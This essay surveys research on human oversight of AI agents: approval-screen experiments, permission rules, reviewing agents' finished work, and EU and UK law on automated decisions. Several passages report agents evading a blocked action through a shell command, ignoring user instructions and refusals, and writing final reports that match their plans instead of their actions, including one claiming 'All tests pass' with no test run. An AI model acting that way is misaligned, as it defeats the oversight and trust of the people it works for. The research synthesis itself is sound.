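### Four versions of the approval screen

In the same paper, published in November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen solves these problems. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, six harmful and six harmless, which made 960 decisions in total.

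The simplest screen had a short description of the action. The next added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The last contained the same facts as the third, but organised them around the consequence. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, but not whether this was allowed.

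The values of d′ and c in the table follow from the approval rates, with a refusal counted as answering "danger".

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
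| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the simplest screen and the last, and decision time doubled. Reviewers became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and also more willing to refuse.

The change in criterion accounted for much of the drop in approvals of harmful requests. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.26 and only the criterion had changed, reviewers would have approved about 33% of the harmful requests instead of 55%, but they would also have refused about 21% of the harmless ones. Because sensitivity also improved, they approved 24% of the harmful requests and refused 14% of the harmless ones.

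Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the gain from organising it is uncertain. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the organised screen. After adjustment, approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen, but the interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For harmful requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with each screen.

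Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, far more than in ordinary use, and people are likely to refuse less when dangers are rare. Few people with work to finish would keep interrupting the agent by refusing 14% of harmless requests. Answering a hundred prompts would take about 27 minutes with the simplest screen and 55 minutes with the last.

The last screen also depends on an automatic monitor to trace where each file came from. The volunteers always saw correct summaries, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, it flagged 107 of 120 harmful cases, missed seven and lacked the evidence to decide on six. Reviewers who have learned to rely on the summary may be less likely to notice omissions. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk of automation bias and propose testing people with deliberately wrong summaries.

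### Plain words and rules set in advance

Under easier conditions, people without technical training can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

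Many things could explain the difference from 13.6%. The prompts were readable, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were for actions participants should have stopped. Yan's cases were also milder than a clearly dangerous command, and some approvals were probably not mistakes. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. Only 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

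For another group, an AI model screened the actions first. It sent participants ten of the 18 to decide on, including all seven that went too far. Although most of their prompts were now for unwanted actions, these participants still approved those actions 46% of the time. Cutting out harmless prompts didn't by itself make people stricter in this short session.

Another group set rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act. This group stopped only 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still got prompts for most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

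Yan can't explain why this group approved more. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected already, since they reported about as much control as the other groups. People who chose "ask" may have seen it as a cautious middle setting, but it only postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions without blocking anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, although they couldn't have known in advance what the assistant would try to read.

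### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people don't always notice their own habituation. The 910 testers who approved a clearly dangerous command also suggest that careful reading is less common than people believe.

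In interviews, developers gave several reasons for this. One found it exhausting to read every request. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A third said that, with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and only test the result.

Developers do pay closer attention to riskier requests. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. More than half said they would never let an agent act with full administrator rights. Focusing on risky requests is sensible when attention is limited, but it works only if the danger is visible in the request. The malicious setup script and the file for the auditor would both look routine.

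Almost all the developers (98%) were more willing to let an agent read than to let it make changes. Reading can expose secrets such as passwords and access keys, even though it seems harmless because it changes nothing. Leaks of such secrets made up 17% of the confirmed incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied. Users can't undo a leak by restoring a backup, as they can with a deleted file. Most of the developers (62%) said they would never grant access to sensitive data, but they may still do so by accident if a prompt doesn't show what the agent is about to read.

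Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Some researchers have proposed systems that use a user's past answers to decide when to stop asking. If the user answered in a hurry, the system will learn from approvals that may not reflect what the user wants. A system that learned from users who approve 97% of prompts would infer that they want almost everything approved.

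A refusal can also be ambiguous. A person who refuses a command may object only to that command or to the whole approach, and the usual prompt has a single "no" for both. One developer turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals.

The agent may therefore reach the same result in a way the user never sees. Zhong and colleagues describe cases in which a rule stopped an agent from opening a file with its built-in reader, and the agent read the file with a shell command instead. When the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the system instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The model can ignore this instruction, and in 38 of the 290 reports a model had ignored an explicit instruction from its user.

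## Checking an agent's finished work

A user can also skip the approval prompts, let the agent finish, and check the work afterwards. They may have the agent's original plan, the log of its actions, its final report, and the result itself to check. One longer review then replaces dozens of small decisions, and the user can see how the steps fit together. For example, someone who reads the whole log can notice that a file the agent sent to an auditor contained raw invoice data, even though the approval prompt for that step would have looked harmless.

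Reviewing an agent's finished work comes too late for actions that take effect immediately, such as deleting a shared branch. The review works as a last check only if the result waits for approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website whose agent can't publish pages or write to the live database. It submits all its work as proposed changes, which the owner can inspect, run, revise or reject.

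The reviewer's job is also less clearly defined than that of someone answering a prompt about a single action. Finished work may contain several errors or none, and the reviewer has to decide where to look.

### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent to do them with. In a third of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another third, its code failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the rest, the code had a *silent defect*, an error that the tests didn't catch. The programmers knew from the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

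Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in that task but only 8% in the hardest one, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

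Almost everyone checked something, as the table shows.

| How far participants got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Received the faulty code | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. Most of the failures happened early, when people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, they misread evidence of the defect.

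Programming skill helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure (50%), but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so the gap between 50% and 9% is due more to the low second figure than to any large improvement after seeing the agent fail.

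Participants improved more clearly between the two halves of the session. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They targeted their checks better and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

### How little confidence reveals

Participants who missed a silent defect usually felt sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants' confidence was almost no help in judging whether the code worked. In the first half of the session, it averaged 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they hadn't.

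Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether a participant had caught the defect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the longer figure includes time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes of checking wouldn't necessarily have revealed the missed defects.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat useful. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing checks by the same person, because some people call every check thorough. Counting keystrokes would have been misleading, since participants spent more of the time without typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they didn't (43%), probably because they stopped to read and think.

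Users' confidence is no more reliable when an agent deceives them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic everyday and professional tasks with an agent that was deceiving them. Only 8.6% noticed, although 75.3% felt confident they could perceive the risks of AI. In some tasks, specialists were more likely than others to be deceived.

The two percentages measure different things, since someone can know a lot about AI risks and still not suspect the agent they are using. The participants had no particular reason to expect deception, but most real users don't expect it either. A user who knows only what the agent has reported has no independent evidence that the report is wrong, whereas the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could catch a faulty risk score because they had heard the call themselves.

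### Shortcuts that developers take

Few people review everything an agent does. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards.

The developers found it hard to check the agent's finished code because they hadn't written it. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Corrections added to the work, because an agent asked to fix one problem might change other parts of the code too. The developer then had to review all of it again.

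The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the work for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The first shortcut relies on agents following their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, action logs and final reports from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. Agents that stated a plan abandoned an average of 28% of its steps. That isn't necessarily a fault, and developers were no more likely to change the code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of its actions. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that the two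 match even though the agent did something else.

Passing tests are better evidence, but only about the things they test. All of the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment passed the tests. A developer also needs to see the test results, not just the agent's account of them. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run.

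Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is unlikely to reveal that a program handles refunds wrongly.

The fourth shortcut is the riskiest, because people use it where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Matching answers help only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

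Some users ask the agent to check its own work, and most agents do so anyway. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents that work through typed commands tried to verify nearly every finished solution. When a check flagged an error, the error was real about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they correctly found. Users should take an agent's warning about its own work seriously, but they shouldn't be very reassured when it finds nothing wrong.

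Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and they are probably right about low-stakes work. One developer let an agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Another developer still read and approved every line of serious software, because coworkers relied on that developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions.

### Too much detail or too little

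Agents' reports at the end of a session are short. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them in its report. On average, a report referred to about one action in 11. When an AI model tried to use the report alone to reconstruct the kinds of action an agent had taken, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

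A summary has to leave most things out, but the reader can't tell whether the missing parts matter. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

Reading the full log avoids the omissions but is slow and tedious. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies on this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who worked with a web-browsing agent.

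In the first study, participants used the agent's normal display, which lists every step with summaries in between. Many found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

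The second study compared three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65% but took longer. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still misread a price, and a flowchart of its steps won't show the mistake.

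For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
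| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the original display. The study had too few participants to rule out a real improvement or decline in accuracy.

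The rise in confidence among people who were wrong is more worrying. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement marked as complete in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. A reviewer who sees a row of ticks may feel that someone has already checked the work.

### Tools that link claims to evidence

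Other researchers have tried to show reviewers the evidence itself. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, first studied records of agents completing 96 web tasks. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only about three mattered for checking the answer. The researchers' tool, HANSEL, uses an AI model to pick out the pages the agent relied on. It reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the evidence.

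Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and could correct any mistakes they found. They used HANSEL for four of the tasks and an ordinary display with links to sources for the others. On the tasks they got right, they averaged 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. They reached the correct answer in 82% of tasks with HANSEL and 75% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 tasks with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without.

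Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. As with the new display in the previous study, people became faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate. Some checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected but didn't look closely at whether it had done them correctly.

The time saved may still be valuable outside the laboratory. Participants in these experiments had to check every answer, whereas a busy user can skip the check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort, or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. If a tool leads people to check answers they would otherwise have accepted unread, it could prevent errors even if it makes each check no better, though none of these trials measured this effect.

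Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, turned an agent's completed task into a diagram of its steps and the information that passed between them. The 20 participants understood the work better and found more errors with the diagram than without it. Participants' checks succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. But they chose how to check, so the more careful participants may simply have compared more sources.

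Another approach involves the user before the work is finished. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built a spreadsheet agent that pauses after each meaningful change, explains it and shows the formula, so the user can question or edit that step. In a trial, the 16 participants explained this agent's work more fully than an ordinary agent's, and they felt more in control.

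Participants completed 53% of the task requirements with the new agent and 50% with the ordinary one. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires users to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. Their results support this conclusion for users' understanding of the work, but not for its correctness. One participant also said they felt less need to check the work thoroughly because they trusted the new agent more.

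### When checking is easier than doing

Some results are quick to check even if they took a long time to find. If an agent reports an apartment in Detroit at a certain rent, the user can check the rent by opening the listing. But if the agent says it is the cheapest student apartment in the city, the user can't confirm that from the listing and may have to repeat the search.

Seeing how an agent searched can help a user check its work. Zhang and colleagues, who built HANSEL, describe an agent that looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user who saw the reopened search page could spot the wrong location and correct it without starting again. But correct search settings don't prove that the agent read all the results.

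Requests for "all" of something have the same problem. When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, five of the ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't looked through one section of the site. In the third study, a participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

Experts seem to find omissions harder to catch as well. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then had experts review the assessments. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. The experts could tell good assessments from bad ones to some extent, but they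 leaned towards accepting what they reviewed.

Checking is also easier when the reviewer knows what a correct result must look like. A reviewer who realises that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out can test a billing program in seconds, without understanding the rest of the code. Otherwise, they may have to study the whole program, which can take longer than someone who knew the subject would have needed to write it.

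Even when a thorough check is possible, it can use up most of the time that the agent saved. Suppose that the reviewer redoes a task by hand whenever they find an error. If t is the time to do the task by hand, v is the time to check it, e is the share of the agent's results that are wrong, and h is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, then

average time per task = v + e × h × t

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand and the agent gets 20% of its results wrong.

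| Type of check | Time to check | Errors caught | Average time per task | Results still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 6 minutes | 40% | 8.4 minutes | 12% |
| Thorough | 20 minutes | 90% | 25.4 minutes | 2% |

The thorough check leaves far fewer errors but saves less than five minutes compared with doing the task by hand. In a seven-hour day, a reviewer could check 50 tasks quickly or about 16 thoroughly. As agents produce more work, reviewers face more pressure to choose the quick check.

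The thorough check takes 17 more minutes per task and prevents one more wrong result in every ten tasks, so preventing each error takes about 170 minutes. That time is worth spending if a wrong result would cause more than three hours of extra work, as a mistake in a company payroll easily could. It probably isn't worth spending on a prototype that someone will demonstrate once and throw away.

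## What the law asks of human review, and who bears the blame

Employers can't always decide how much checking is worth the time, because European law requires human oversight of some automated systems. It also gives people extra rights when an important decision about them is fully automated.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, so the clerk's fraud program would normally qualify. A coding agent and its approval prompts normally fall outside this class.

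The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

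Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Mackworth's volunteers did no better after he told them to be on high alert, and physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse when ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer must catch, though a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if it misses most errors.

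Providers and deployers also control different causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen, while the deployer decides how many files a clerk must clear in a day. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so a clerk may have a well-designed override button but only 30 seconds to review each file.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. If each person wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9%. The real figure is probably higher, because two people comparing the same photographs tend to make some of the same mistakes. Lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate,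 although a false match in these areas could lead to someone being detained.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as benefits software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so the clerk's office could keep its present program unchanged until then.

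### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

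The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human who does very little. If a clerk's click makes a decision partly human, the ban no longer applies, and the claimant loses the rights that come with an automated decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2017 draft guidelines. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp a machine's output, and a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

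The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

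In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would have no duty to explain it, and the bank generally wouldn't know how. The CJEU also held that Article 22 of the GDPR bans such decisions in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. Scoring remains lawful where an exception applies.

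The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score. Such findings can be hard to make, because a careful loan officer would also agree with a very accurate score nearly every time. The 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal is therefore better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 0.58% of profiles that Polish clerks changed.

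Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. An early draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop that amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. In October, the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their position on the package.

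The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, replaced a general ban with a more permissive system with safeguards.

Before the wording changed, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had begun looking at how employers use software to score job applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software was making them. In one example, a manager reads the applications marked green and glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections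 as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject them.

The manager studies the most likely candidates and skims the rest, as a busy reviewer has good reason to do. But the ICO expects meaningful human involvement for every candidate. Employers who can't provide it may let the software decide, as long as they give candidates information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. This can be better for a rejected candidate than a token review, because they learn that a machine turned them down and can challenge the decision.

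### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them, and argued that this approach is mistaken. Research suggests that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, since they miss the algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. Asking for "meaningful" oversight doesn't help if people can't provide it. The condition therefore leaves most of the risk in place while making the algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

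Writing about AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely consider whether they can realistically do it.

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

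The evidence for Green's premise is strong but not uniform. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many cases where a faulty score was too low. This is a reason to test oversight before relying on it, as Green suggests, rather than to assume it always fails. A basic test needn't be expensive. If an agency gave its clerks 100 files with wrong recommendations and they caught 40, it would know their catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

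A harder problem for Green's proposal is that if an agency has to prove that a new system works, but doesn't have to prove the same of its old process, it may meanwhile keep an old process that makes more mistakes. A fair test would compare clerks using the program against clerks alone and the program alone.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues are more optimistic. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), they set out four conditions that an overseer must meet. The table compares these with the EU's rules and with failures described in earlier sections.

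| Condition | Closest requirement in the AI Act | How the reviewer can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enough power to change the outcome | Authority, and the ability to override or stop the system | The clerk needs a supervisor's permission to reject a recommendation |
| Access to the relevant facts | Understanding of the system's limits and output | The prompt doesn't show what the script will do |
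| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias | The user has already answered 50 prompts |
| Intentions that suit the role | None stated directly | The user mainly wants the agent to finish |

The law covers the last two rows least, and an ordinary person differs most from a trained operator on those same points. A company can give someone authority and information in writing, but it can't write a rule that keeps them alert or makes them want to find a problem.

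A designer can use the four conditions to see why oversight is failing, but not to predict how many errors a reviewer who meets all four will catch, so an agency would still need the kind of trial that Green wants.

### Can a review that catches few errors be worth having?

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it prevents harm. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one of nine roles a person can serve. Others include stopping a system in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, and slowing things down. They criticise lawmakers for requiring a human without deciding which role they want filled. The roles can conflict, since someone meant to slow a process down will hinder a job that needs quick corrections.

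A low catch rate is therefore not always a reason to remove the reviewer. But the reviewer's other roles have their own requirements, and someone who approves decisions without properly examining them meets few of those requirements.

Dignity is the hardest to measure. A claimant may reasonably want a person to consider their circumstances before the state stops their rent money, even if that person nearly always agrees with the computer. But this only means something if the clerk reads the file. A signature after 1.2 seconds adds no consideration of a patient's case, and it may mislead the patient into thinking that a doctor weighed it.

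The case for appeals is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the first reviewer. Suppose a program stops 2,000 payments and 100 of those decisions are wrong. If 40% of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 5% of the others do, the office receives 135 appeals, of which 40 are justified. About 30% of the appealed decisions are therefore wrong, compared with 5% of all the stopped payments. The claimant can also explain the suspicious income and send a payslip, which gives the appeal officer information the first clerk lacked.

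But in this example, 60 of the 100 people wrongly refused never appeal. If only 5% of the 100 appealed, roughly the share of patients that Cigna reportedly expected to appeal, 95 of the mistakes would stand. Appeals also come too late when the harm is irreversible. They are a good addition to a check at the start, but they replace it poorly, especially when the people affected are ill, frightened or short of time.

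A reviewer can answer for a decision only if they had the time, information and power to decide differently. If they lacked any of these, the organisation is blaming them for a decision they had no real chance to change.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for an accident although they had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

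One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They received much of the blame, although the designers had chosen what the light would show.

The crash in Tempe fits the idea less well, because the Uber operator could have watched the road and braked. Still, prosecutors charged her and not Uber, whose decisions had made her the last safeguard.

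One way to judge whether blame is fair is to ask whether someone else in the same position would have done the same thing. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If a similar command destroyed a company's database, the company could discipline the employee who approved it, but someone else would probably have approved it too. A screen that made the danger obvious, or an account without permission to delete the database, would do more to prevent another accident.

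The AI Act avoids part of this problem because its penalties apply to providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, not to the individual clerk. But it doesn't stop an employer from blaming the clerk afterwards.

### Moving the loss to the bank

British payment rules show what can happen when the loss moves to someone else. In *authorised push payment fraud*, a criminal tricks a customer into sending money, for example by posing as their bank or selling a car that doesn't exist. The customer is the last human check. They type the account details, perhaps see a warning, and press "confirm".

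Whether a bank was liable for a payment used to depend mostly on whether the customer had consented to it. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Barclays had no duty to refuse payments totalling £700,000 that a customer had clearly authorised, even though fraudsters had deceived her. Many banks refunded some victims under a voluntary code, but a victim's chances of a refund depended partly on which bank they used.

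Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities when they make bank transfers within the UK. It does not help an employee at a larger company who pays a fake invoice, and it would not have helped the Barclays customer, whose money went abroad.

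A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance in ignoring a specific warning or failing to report the fraud promptly. The bank has to prove the negligence, and it can't use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, also warned banks not to rely on standard warnings that every customer sees, so a bank can't avoid refunding customers by adding another box for them to click through. Banks can also deduct up to £100 from most refunds, which gives customers some reason to be careful.

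The regulator reported that victims recovered 86% of the money lost in cases covered by the rule during its first three months. Banks now bear most of the loss in these cases, although some of the victims would have received refunds under the voluntary code anyway. The figure doesn't show that fraud has fallen.

Banks' incentive to prevent fraud has changed more clearly. Suppose a bank could stop £10 million of fraud a year by holding suspicious transfers for a day, at a cost of £4 million in staff time and annoyed customers. If customers bear the fraud losses, the bank pays £4 million and saves nothing. If it must reimburse half, it saves £5 million and comes out £1 million ahead. Since late 2024, the government has let banks delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reason to suspect fraud.

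Splitting the cost can also discourage the first bank from acting. If the same measure cost £7 million, it would still prevent more loss than it cost, but the first bank would save only £5 million and might not adopt it. However, the split gives the receiving bank a reason to find and close the accounts that criminals use, which the victim could never have done. The arrangement makes sense because both banks, unlike the customer, can see patterns across thousands of payments.

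Refunds could make customers less careful, as Herley's argument about refundable losses implies. This matters less if their care prevented little fraud. Banks may also become too cautious and block legitimate payments, because they bear more of the cost of missed fraud while customers bear much of the inconvenience of a blocked payment.

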